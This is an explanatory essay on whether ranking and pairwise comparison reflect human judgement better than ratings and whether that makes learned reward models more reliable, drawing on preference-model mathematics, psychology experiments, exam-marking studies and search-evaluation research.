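# Does ranking match how people judge quality, and does that make learned reward models more reliable?

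## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as answering a question helpfully or summarising a long post. People judge samples of the system's output, and training then pushes the system towards the kind of output they judged well. Human judgement is slow and costly, and training needs far more judgements than anyone could collect by hand, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for the judges. It takes a request and an output and returns a numerical score. Developers use the scores to adjust the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, or to pick the best of several outputs. In 2026 the term "reward model" covers both networks that return only a score and language models that write out a judgement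 of which output is better. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in a survey of the field, describe the reward model as a proxy for human preferences.

In a rating, a judge places a single item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. In a pairwise preference, the judge says which of two items is better. In a ranking, the judge puts three or more items in order. A common argument for asking for order is that people naturally judge by ordering things, so an order gives the reward model a steadier target than a score does. Here, "evaluation order" means the order from better to worse, not the sequence in which the judge sees the items.

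This defence contains three claims:

1. People compare items more easily and more consistently than they score them.
2. Their orderings are transitive and stable. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and will still do so next week.
3. A reward model trained on order is more reliable as a result.

The words "as a result" matter because a reward model might benefit from ranking for reasons unrelated to how people judge quality. One of the earliest experiments on the subject suggests that it does.

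### Where the claim comes from

The closest thing to an original statement of the claim comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who scaled the method up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Contractors could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. Because ties were allowed, these are weak preference judgements; a strict judgement forces a choice. The researchers write, without giving figures, that they didn't ask for scores mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores".

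Christiano and colleagues did test scores against comparisons, but with a program that could read the true reward in place of a human judge. They fitted one reward model to the program's choices between clips and another to its exact totals. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots. On the Atari games the two methods gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better. The program makes no more mistakes in scoring than in comparing, so human psychology cannot explain the result on the robots. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the fitting, because rewards on those tasks vary widely in scale, which makes exact totals hard to predict, and comparisons lessen this problem. Researchers would have to rule out this explanation before attributing a gain from comparisons to the way people judge.

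The claim also appears in a textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which explains that scoring is hard for annotators because it is difficult to write a standard they all accept and can follow, and that ranking outputs is more popular. The book also offers a mechanism for the third claim. Different experts score similar outputs inconsistently, which harms a model fitted to absolute scores. The book allows that ratings may work well where data are plentiful and consistent annotation is cheap. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which presents a method of training language models on human feedback, mentions in passing that comparing summaries is more reliable than rating them one by one.

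*DataMan* (2025), a paper on choosing documents to train language models on, argues instead that rating documents singly "aligns well with human judgment" and that pairwise judgements work poorly when two documents differ only slightly in quality. A person deciding whether a document is good enough does not need to know which of two good documents is better. The paper supports its claim by comparing two sets of machine-made annotations of 58,824 documents, which is weak evidence of how people judge. Still, the paper shows that supporters of rating, like supporters of ranking, claim to match human judgment.

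The claim as usually stated also overlooks the difference between comparing pairs and ranking longer lists. Choosing the better of two answers is plausibly easier than scoring either, but the same may not be true of putting nine answers in order. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings burden annotators more than pairs do, though they carry more information. Stanford's *Conclusion* to its textbook on learning from human preferences points out that ratings convey amount as well as order, but have calibration problems because one judge's 5 may be another's 6.

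### How a reward model turns order into scores

A judge who picks the better of two answers supplies no number, yet the reward model must return one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as the canonical basis for reward models. It gives each item a score r and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

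P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead in score grows.

Training works backwards from the judges' choices to the scores. For each pair, the developers compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

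Suppose the reward model currently gives answers A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. The rule then produces these figures.

| Pair | Difference in scores | Chance that the judge prefers the first | Loss if the judge does | Loss if the judge prefers the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| B and C | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| A and C | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

If a judge prefers A to C, the model changes little. If the judge prefers C to A, the loss is about sixteen times larger, and training raises C's score and lowers A's. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict, which is 0.12 when the judge prefers A and 0.88 when the judge prefers C. Training averages these gradients over many thousands of pairs, and the scores settle where they best fit the whole collection.

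Under this rule, only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same table. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank one answer above another without any fixed score that marks an answer as good, whereas a rating of 6 out of 7 is at least meant to show that an answer is good.

The second feature is that the model infers the size of the gap between A and B from how often judges choose A, since no judge says how much better it is. A split of 73 to 27 becomes a gap of 1, and a unanimous vote would push the gap up without limit if nothing else in training held it back. But judges may split because two answers are close in quality or because the judges were tired and careless, and the rule treats both splits alike. Christiano and colleagues partly corrected for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however large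 the true difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, goes further by modelling each label as the product of a judge with limited capacity to evaluate, and argues that standard reward modelling conflates two forms of ambiguity in a comparison.

Developers can use rankings in the same way by splitting them into pairs. A ranking of K items gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. If an annotator ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, the developers record six pairs: A beat B, C and D; B beat C and D; and C beat D. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used this method to collect comparisons faster. Its labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking.

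Those pairs are not independent, since the same few answers recur across them. When the OpenAI researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs.

The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry, keeps a ranking whole by treating it as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best item from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking A first is 67% and the chance of then picking B over C is 73%, so the full order A, B, C has a probability of 49%. With only two items, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry.

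### Transitivity and cycles

Both models give each item a single score, so their preferences are transitive. If r_A is greater than r_B, and r_B is greater than r_C, then r_A is greater than r_C. This does not depend on the logistic function and is true of any system that gives each item one number and favours the higher number, whether or not the people who trained it had transitive preferences.

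Bradley-Terry requires more than transitivity, because differences in scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C must be about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. If A beat C only 75% of the time, the preferences would still be transitive but would not fit the model.

No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these wins happened 73% of the time, A would have to score one point above B, B one point above C, and C one point above A, which would put A three points above itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, compare this pattern to rock, paper, scissors and say that real preferences often show it.

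A sensible judge can produce a cycle without making a careless choice. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes one way this happens: the items differ in several respects, and different respects prevail in different comparisons. Suppose three answers to a medical question rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity. A judge who prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three respects will choose A over B (accuracy and brevity), B over C (accuracy and clarity) and C over A (clarity and brevity). If three judges each cared about a different one of these respects, their majority preferences would form the same cycle. This is how a group can cycle even when every individual in it is transitive, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes.

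Developers can avoid this restriction. Huang and colleagues keep the ordinary difference in scores and add a second term, computed from a list of numbers attached to each answer, that can represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes an earlier model of this kind, on the ground that a single score imposes a total ordering that human judgements may not have. Whether the added complexity is worthwhile depends on how often people's preferences form cycles. Standard training still runs on data that contain a cycle, and produces scores that are a compromise between the conflicting preferences.

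The pairs within a ranking can't show how often people's preferences cycle, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. A judge who would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A in separate comparisons must still put one answer first when ranking all three. Every pair that developers later extract from the ranking will be consistent with the others. So finding no cycles within any one of InstructGPT's rankings would not show that the labelers had transitive preferences.

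Researchers can test transitivity only if a judge, human or machine, compares each pair separately. Since any judge may slip on a single choice, researchers often test how frequently the judge makes each choice instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, warn that a language model judging pairs one by one may prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. They resolve such conflicts before using the results for training.

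### Four meanings of "reliable"

The third claim is that ranking makes reward models more reliable, but the literature uses "reliable" and related terms to mean at least four things.

Agreement between judges is the share of judgements on which two people give the same answer. The InstructGPT paper reports that the labelers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), judges picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers on only 38% of items for sentiment and 46% for summaries. The two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time on pairs and a quarter of the time on sets of four. Measured as a fraction of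 the distance from chance to perfect agreement, 72.6% on pairs becomes about 45%, and 60% on sets of four becomes about 47%. Neither figure supports the claim that people compare better than they score, since that would require ratings of the same items by the same people.

A judge may also agree or disagree with their own earlier judgment. The second claim is that judgments are stable in this sense, and there are reasons to doubt it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that human preferences drift constantly with experience, whereas the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that people had expressed between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This figure does not measure how often people disagree with themselves,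 because someone can miss a swap and still make the original choice again when shown the same two texts afresh.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that when a language model repeatedly judged the same fixed set of answers, its rewards varied less if it ranked the answers together than if it scored each alone. The average variance fell from 0.026 to 0.016, a reduction of 37.6%. This is consistent with the steadier-target claim for a machine judge, but variance also depends on how widely each method spreads its rewards, so the drop may not come entirely from steadier judgement.

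Prediction is the share of new human judgements that the reward model gets right. Disagreement among judges limits this share. If two judges drawn at random agree 73% of the time, even a perfect model, which always picks the more popular answer, will match a single judge at most about 84% of the time. *SLiC-HF* reports 73.23% for a network that reads two summaries together and picks one, against 71.34% for a network that scores each summary alone. The paper calls the first network a "ranking model", although it works on pairwise preferences. Its higher score shows that the form of the network matters. The people in that study only made comparisons, so the result does not show that comparisons are better feedback than ratings.

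Switching a judge from rating answers to ranking them can make it more accurate but less consistent. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, the language model Qwen3-235B picked the better of two answers 58% of the time when it scored answers singly and 70% when it ranked all the candidates at once. Its consistency across rewordings of the same request fell from 40% to 16%. Whether ranking is "more reliable" for this model therefore depends on whether the term means accuracy or consistency.

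Developers ultimately care about whether training on the reward model yields better outputs. InstructGPT succeeded by that standard, since labelers preferred the outputs of its largest version to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. But OpenAI did not train a comparison version on ratings, so we can't tell what the rankings contributed.

Better prediction of preferences does not guarantee better outputs. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from the same small language model on the same preference data. One returned only a score, and the other wrote out a judgement. The one that wrote judgements was much better at picking the better of two responses, but most of that advantage disappeared when each model supplied the rewards for training another model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way they turned comparisons into scores, which was to use the probability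 the judge assigned to its verdict. That probability reflects the judge's confidence as well as the quality of the response, and it tends to collapse when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. When they rebuilt the rewards from rankings of the responses, the trained model's result on AlpacaEval2, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%.

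## Judging one thing at a time or side by side: experiments in psychology

Psychologists asked people to choose between pairs of things decades before anyone trained a reward model, and people who say that comparing is easier than scoring usually cite that work. It began with Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, who wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting.

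### Thurstone's law

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who sees the same two samples of handwriting on two occasions may prefer a different one each time. Thurstone inferred that the impression a sample makes is not fixed. It varies around a most common value, and that value is the sample's place on the scale. On any one occasion the person picks whichever sample happens to make the better impression. The closer two samples are, the more often the weaker one wins, so the share of wins reveals the distance between them:

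S_A − S_B = z × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the positions of items A and B on the scale. σ_A and σ_B are the spreads (standard deviations) of the impressions they make, and r is the correlation between the two impressions when a person looks at both. z is A's share of wins converted to a score using the normal curve. A share of 50% gives a z of 0, 71% gives 0.55 and 84% gives 1.

The full law has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone set out five cases, most of which add assumptions to simplify it. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the two impressions are uncorrelated and that every item has the same spread, which serves as the unit. The distance is then 1.41 × z. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling". Replacing its normal curve with the logistic function gives the Bradley-Terry model, so reward models use a form of this coarse version.

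Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which equal shares of wins correspond to unequal gaps in perceived quality. People prefer handwriting sample B to A 71% of the time, and C to B 71% of the time. If impressions of all three samples varied equally, the two gaps would be equal. But if impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as those of A, and impressions of C one and a half times as much as those of B, the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. Bradley-Terry would make the two gaps the same in both cases.

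Looking at two items together should steady a judgement when the correlation r is positive. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both samples than usual, which would inflate a separate rating but cancels out in a comparison. If the judge's impressions of each sample have a spread of 1, the difference between two ratings made in unrelated moods has a spread of 1.41. For two samples seen side by side with a correlation of 0.8, the spread is only 0.63. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine sample makes its neighbour look worse. For complex items such as handwriting, he thought it safe to set r to zero, which makes a comparison exactly as noisy as the difference between two separate ratings.

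The law gives a way to measure quality from comparisons, but it leaves open whether people are better at comparing than at rating. It also cannot show that they compare correctly. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that there is no objective criterion of correctness for such judgements, only the proportion of judgements that are alike.

### Naming tones

Good evidence shows that people compare more finely than they score, but it comes from much simpler things than handwriting. In an absolute identification experiment, a listener learns a number for each of a set of tones, then hears one tone at a time and gives its number. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected results from many such experiments. Listeners almost never confused two or three tones, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter added, an answer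 conveyed only about 2.5 bits of information, the same as naming one of about six tones without error (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). People do far better when they only have to tell two of these tones apart.

Miller noticed the match between the seven-point rating scale and the number of categories, but suspected a coincidence. The tones also differed only in pitch, and Miller reported that people can identify more items when the items differ in several respects at once, as two essays or two chatbot answers do. These are reasons to doubt that a seven-point scale is about as fine as human judgement gets.

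To explain why people are so bad at this, Stewart, Brown and Chater proposed in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) that listeners do not use any lasting memory of how high each tone is. Instead, they work out every answer from the difference between the current tone and the previous one, and the feedback about the previous one. Suppose there are ten evenly spaced tones, and the experimenter has just told the listener that the last one was number 4. If the next tone sounds two steps higher, the listener answers 6. On this relative judgement model, people compare items even when they are asked to score them one at a time.

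The model fits a well-known problem in these experiments, that answers depend on what came just before. The same three researchers had studied this effect in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* (2002), where people sorted simple items into two categories. People classified a borderline item more accurately after a distant member of the opposite category than after a distant member of its own.

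Other psychologists hold that people do keep absolute standards in memory. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the relative model predicts which answers people give but not how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump from one item to the next, and that the model could reproduce this only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials instead of summary plots, but he conceded that the predicted improvement is too small.

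Unevenly spaced items pose another difficulty, because "two steps higher" does not help a listener who doesn't know where the steps are. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, accept that people must then remember how the categories are laid out, but argue that this is less than remembering what each item is like in absolute terms. This is still a concession, since it means that some of the standard is held in long-term memory.

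*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* raises a more direct objection to the relative model. If people name items by judging the jump from the previous one, they should be good at judging jumps. But when people in an experiment had to report the size of the jump in length between one line and the line before it, they did poorly. This result doesn't count against pairwise preferences, because a person who can't say how much longer one line is may still see at once which is longer.

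The relative model doesn't carry over directly to rating text, because it needs feedback as its starting point and nobody can tell an annotator the correct score for an essay. The effect of the previous item probably does carry over. If an annotator gives a 5 partly because of the answer they read a minute earlier, the reward model receives the 5 but no information about that earlier answer. A pairwise preference at least records what the judge was comparing with.

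### When comparison reverses the judgement

The tone experiments have right answers, so finer judgements are better. When people judge value, seeing two things together can change which one they prefer. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said what they would pay for each, while others saw only one. *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, on the website Read the Sequences, gives the average prices.

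| How students saw the dictionaries | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | $24 | $20 |
| Both side by side | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap between the students who each saw only one dictionary is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions is much stronger evidence (p < 0.001).

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate in isolation. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the condition of the cover. A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries, and takes that into account.

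This suggests that people could rate better if they knew what the numbers meant, and Hsee tested that with two CD players. One had better sound, given as a distortion figure of 0.003% against 0.01%, and the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the better sound and $256 for the larger capacity. Students who saw both offered $228 and $204, reversing the order. Hsee then told other students that distortion ranges from 0.002% in the best players to 0.012% in the worst. Those who saw only one player now offered $222 for the better sound and $177 for the larger capacity, the same order as in the side-by-side comparison.

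In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) found the same thing with an ordinary rating scale. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score in an invented exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an applicant with a score of 1,100 an average rating of 5.13, and one with a score of 1,400 an average of 5.84. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores gave average ratings of 3.04 and 8.30. The first group lacked information, not the ability to rate, and a comparison is only one way of supplying that information. Written guidelines with examples of good and bad answers might also supply it to annotators.

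Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as two ends of a continuum, because people who judge items one after another remember the earlier ones. An annotator who has scored two hundred answers, for example, has a fair idea of how much their quality varies. The large reversals come mostly from experiments in which each person saw a single item, so the difference between rating and comparing is probably smaller in a long annotation job.

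Most of us would say that the side-by-side prices for the dictionaries are the sensible ones, and the same is true of Hsee's (1998) ice cream experiment. People who saw one serving offered more for 7 ounces in an overfilled cup than for 8 ounces in an underfilled one, but people who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk to a society of psychologists who work on research methods, reports a replication with 403 people. The preference for less when options were seen alone held up in all three experiments repeated. There was weaker support for the preference for more when people saw both, and the case for comparison depends on that result.

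In other cases it is much less clear that comparison gives the better answer. Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated them one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. A person who takes the extra $100 may be thinking clearly, or may have lost sight of the unfairness. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments cannot settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

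Pairwise preferences and ratings used to train a reward model may therefore differ in how much weight annotators give each quality, as well as in noise. Suppose that one chatbot answer is more thorough and another is more pleasant to read. If thoroughness is hard to judge in isolation, annotators who compare the answers will give it more weight than annotators who rate them one at a time. Reward models trained on the two kinds of data will then favour different answers, and collecting more judgements will not remove the difference.

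### Comparative judgement in exam marking

Examiners have tried both methods on work that is about as long and varied as a chatbot's answers. Usually an examiner reads one script and marks it against a scheme. In comparative judgement, a pool of examiners pick the better of two scripts at a time, and a Bradley-Terry-type statistical model turns their choices into a score for each script. The method is based on the idea that people are better at comparing items than at giving them marks, according to *Comparative Judgement*, an explanation by the English exam board AQA.

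Comparative judgement produces consistent scores. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites a review of 16 exercises in which the reliability of the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. A reliability of 1 would mean that none of the differences between scripts' scores came from noise in the judging. Scores are usually less reliable when examiners mark essays with a scheme.

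But some reasons for this have little to do with how well people compare. In comparative judgement several examiners see each script, whereas in ordinary marking one or two do, and averaging more opinions reduces noise whatever form the opinions take. Comparison also removes differences in severity, since a harsh examiner is harsh on both scripts, as in Thurstone's example of the generous mood. That is an advantage over raw marks, though a statistician can also adjust marks for severity. The reliability figure may also be too high, particularly when software chooses each new pair based on earlier results.

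Benton and Gallacher argued in 2018 that much of comparative judgement's apparent advantage over marking comes from "fancy statistics". They applied the kind of modelling that comparative judgement uses to marks that several examiners had given each essay. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* instead removed the modelling from published comparative judgement studies. Raw scores made the results less reliable or less valid in only about a fifth of cases, so the modelling is often unnecessary once examiners have made their comparisons. These results don't show how well ordinary marks would have done with as many examiners per script, which is the comparison we would need.

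Kelly and colleagues make the more basic complaint that advocates of comparative judgement claim plenty of evidence that people compare better than they score, but rarely cite anything except Thurstone and Donald Laming, an experimental psychologist. Thurstone worked with things that a person can take in almost at once, such as short statements and handwriting, and he doubted that his method suited very mixed material. Laming wrote that all judgements are comparisons of one thing with another and that they are "little better than ordinal", but advocates seldom quote the second part. He thought people were better at comparing than at scoring but not especially good at either, and he concluded that exams should stick to questions with objective answers.

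It is also unclear whether examiners given two long scripts really compare them. They have to read one and then the other, and by the end of the second they may be checking each against a standard in their heads, which the method was supposed to avoid. For *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?*, researchers watched examiners at work and asked them to think aloud. The examiners used a variety of methods. Some could choose between two scripts only by first marking each in the usual way, so their preferences record only which mark was higher.

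Kelly and colleagues think evidence for the psychological claim probably exists in other fields, but that advocates have not gathered it. In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) responded on behalf of the criticised researchers, but mainly to a different charge, that these researchers treat comparative judgement as valid by definition. They deny this and list studies in which its scores correlate with test results, grades and teachers' estimates. These studies are good evidence that comparison can measure what examiners care about, but they neither support nor weaken the psychological claim.

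### What "natural" could mean

A single comparison is often quicker than marking a script, which may be what people mean when they call comparing natural, but comparing a whole set of scripts can take longer than marking it. Kelly and colleagues report one study in which examiners took 33 seconds to compare two science reports and 51 seconds to mark one. Recommendations range from 5 to 25 comparisons per script. Since each comparison covers two scripts, 100 scripts need between 250 and 1,250 comparisons, which would take between 2.3 and 11.5 hours at 33 seconds each. Marking all 100 once would take 1.4 hours. Comparing is more competitive when the work is longer. In a study of primary school writing, the faster half of the comparisons took 3 minutes 15 seconds on average, against an estimated 15 to 20 minutes to mark a script in detail. At those speeds, 100 scripts would take between 14 and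 68 hours to compare and between 25 and 33 hours to mark. An annotator may well find each comparison easier even when the developer has to pay for more hours.

"Natural" may also mean more consistent, but consistency depends a good deal on who is judging. Jones and Inglis report that when postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 compared mathematical work, their judgements were unreliable and agreed only modestly with those of research mathematicians, so comparison did not make up for what they didn't know. A group can also be consistent without being right. In a study that Kelly and colleagues cite, students and teachers compared the same kind of work on a chemistry experiment, with reliabilities of 0.89 for the students and 0.87 for the teachers, but the students favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation. A developer who looked only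 at reliability would have no reason to prefer the teachers' judgements.

Choices can also shift more with context than scores do. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* reports that the other options on display affect people's choices more than the prices they say they would pay. The proposed reason is that naming a price makes people think of standards from outside the experiment, such as shop prices for similar goods. If the same holds for text, an annotator's preference between two answers could depend on which other answers are on the screen, and scores based on a firm outside standard would be a steadier target for a reward model.

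Finally, a natural judgement may be one that is closer to what the person values. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) gave students in China a choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were given one of the two tasks without knowing about the other, and rated how they felt on a scale from −4 to +4. Those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41, and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how they felt, although 15 grams looks much better than 5 when the two are compared.

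Like those other students, most people who use a chatbot read one answer and never see the alternative. Annotators who compare two answers may reward a difference that no user would notice, such as a slightly longer list of suggestions. Students who imagined selling 80, 160 or 240 copies of their own book of poems expected very different levels of happiness when they saw all the figures together, but almost the same level when they saw only one. The gap between the two conditions disappeared when success was measured by a professor's grade, so this is less of a worry where people know the scale well. Anvari and colleagues later replicated the result for book sales, though FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome across the two experiments they repeated as mixed.

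## Judges comparing search results

The closest test of whether people's judgements of text are transitive comes from research on search engines. To evaluate a search engine, researchers pay people to judge how well web pages answer a query. Most ask for a grade for each page, but some ask which of two pages is better. Researchers who use comparisons care about transitivity because comparisons are expensive. Fifteen pages make 105 pairs, and a researcher who already knows that A beats B and B beats C would like to infer that A beats C without paying for another judgement.

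### Six trained judges

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, recruited six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages. They took 51 queries from Microsoft's search logs, such as "soda pop and oral hygiene", and collected the top five pages from each of three search engines, which gave about 12 different pages per query. Each judge saw each query once, in one of three formats. In the first, the judge graded every page on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect. In the second, the judge picked the better of two pages. The third was the same as the second, except that the judge could also say they definitely preferred the page they picked. Judges could not call two pages equal, but they could mark a page Bad and never see it again.

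The judges' preferences were transitive in over 99% of triples overall, and in at least 98% for each judge. Rorvig reported in 1990 that undergraduates' preferences between documents were also transitive. Carterette and Bennett thought cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were too rare to be a serious problem (*Evaluation Measures for Preference Judgments*, 2008).

The study's design probably contributed to the 99% figure. Each judge worked through all the pairs for a query, and the winner of each comparison stayed on the screen to be compared with the next page. A judge who remembered putting a page near the top could keep it there without reassessing it. The 99% is good evidence that people stick to one order while they work through a set, but not much evidence that they would give the same order a week later.

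The experiment also compares preferences with grades for the same pages, which is not possible with the agreement figures from InstructGPT. Two judges who compared pages directly agreed on about 75% of pairs. When Carterette and colleagues converted grades into preferences, choosing at random whenever a judge had given both pages the same grade, agreement fell to about 64%. The random choices explain part of that drop, since a five-point scale cannot give twelve pages different grades. Direct comparison would still produce higher agreement if judges really agreed on up to 70% of the same-grade pairs, but grading would produce higher agreement if they agreed on more than 80%. That seems too high, because same-grade pairs are presumably harder than average and judges agreed on only 75% of pairs overall. If theories of relative judgement are right, graders may also have been making comparisons,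 but with whatever page they had just seen.

The judges agreed much less about how much better a page was than about which page was better. When one judge definitely preferred a page, a second judge favoured the same page more than 80% of the time, but definitely preferred it only 13% to 25% of the time.

Judges were also quicker at comparing two pages than at grading one, with a median of 2.9 seconds per comparison and 6.3 seconds per grade. Some of the gap came from familiarity, because judges saw the same pages repeatedly. When a page appeared for the first time, the median comparison took 3.9 seconds, still about 40% less than the median grade. But twelve pages need only 12 grades, while comparing every pair takes 66 comparisons. At the overall medians, grading the set would take a little over a minute and comparing every pair would take about three minutes.

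### A crowd judging every pair

People who label data for reward models usually see only a small share of the pairs, and developers pool their answers. Hui and Berberich tested transitivity under similar conditions in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021, first presented in 2017). They chose twelve queries from TREC, a programme for evaluating search systems. For each query they picked twelve pages that TREC's trained assessors had already graded, four as highly relevant, four as relevant and four as non-relevant.

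Hui and Berberich had at least three crowd workers judge each of the 66 possible pairs of twelve pages. In one version of the task, workers had to say which page was more relevant. In another, they could also call the two pages equivalent. In a third, they graded each page on its own. The researchers took the majority answer for each pair, and where the votes were split, they gave more weight to workers who had done better on test questions.

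They then checked every possible set of three pages, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples per query and 2,640 over the twelve queries. A triple is transitive if the majority answers for its three pairs are consistent with one another. Different workers usually judged the three pairs, so a transitive triple reflects agreement between people more than the consistency of any one person.

Random answers would also produce many transitive triples. If workers must pick one result from each pair, three pairs have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers, and only two of those are cycles (A over B over C over A, and the reverse). Tossing a coin for every pair would make 75% of triples transitive. If ties are allowed, there are 27 possible sets, of which Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, counted 13 as transitive, or 48%. The table compares the totals for all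 twelve queries with what random answers would give.

| Triples | Number | Transitive | Transitive if answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties not allowed | 2,640 | 96% | 75% |
| Ties allowed, all triples | 2,640 | 75% | 48% |
| Ties allowed, no pair tied | 566 | 98% | 75% |
| Ties allowed, one pair tied | 1,296 | 90% | 50% |
| Ties allowed, two or three pairs tied | 778 | 32% | 14% |

Random choices make 75% of triples transitive on average. The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, a page of software documentation, includes an example from 1940 in which a dog chose between every pair of six foods. Of the 20 triples, 15 were transitive and 5 were cycles, the same as the average for random choices. The crowd was far more consistent. With twelve pages, random choices would produce 55 cycles per query on average, and the crowd produced about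 8 when it had to choose.

Amidei suggested that the two baselines might explain why transitivity seemed to hold without ties and fail with them. They explain only part of it. The correction for chance that brings InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement down to about 45% is called kappa, and it works for triples too:

kappa = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means every triple is transitive, and 0 means the answers are no more transitive than random ones. The crowd's kappa was about 0.85 when workers had to choose and 0.51 when they could declare a tie.

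### Why ties break transitivity

The rest of the gap comes mostly from small differences that people fail to notice one at a time but that add up. Suppose a judge can't detect a difference in relevance of less than one point, and pages A, B and C have true relevance scores of 7.2, 6.6 and 6.0. The judge calls A and B equal because they are only 0.6 apart, and does the same for B and C, but prefers A to C because they are 1.2 apart. This breaks transitivity, because two pages that are both equal to B should be equal to each other. It happens even though the pages can be ranked by their true relevance and the judge correctly reported every difference large enough to notice.

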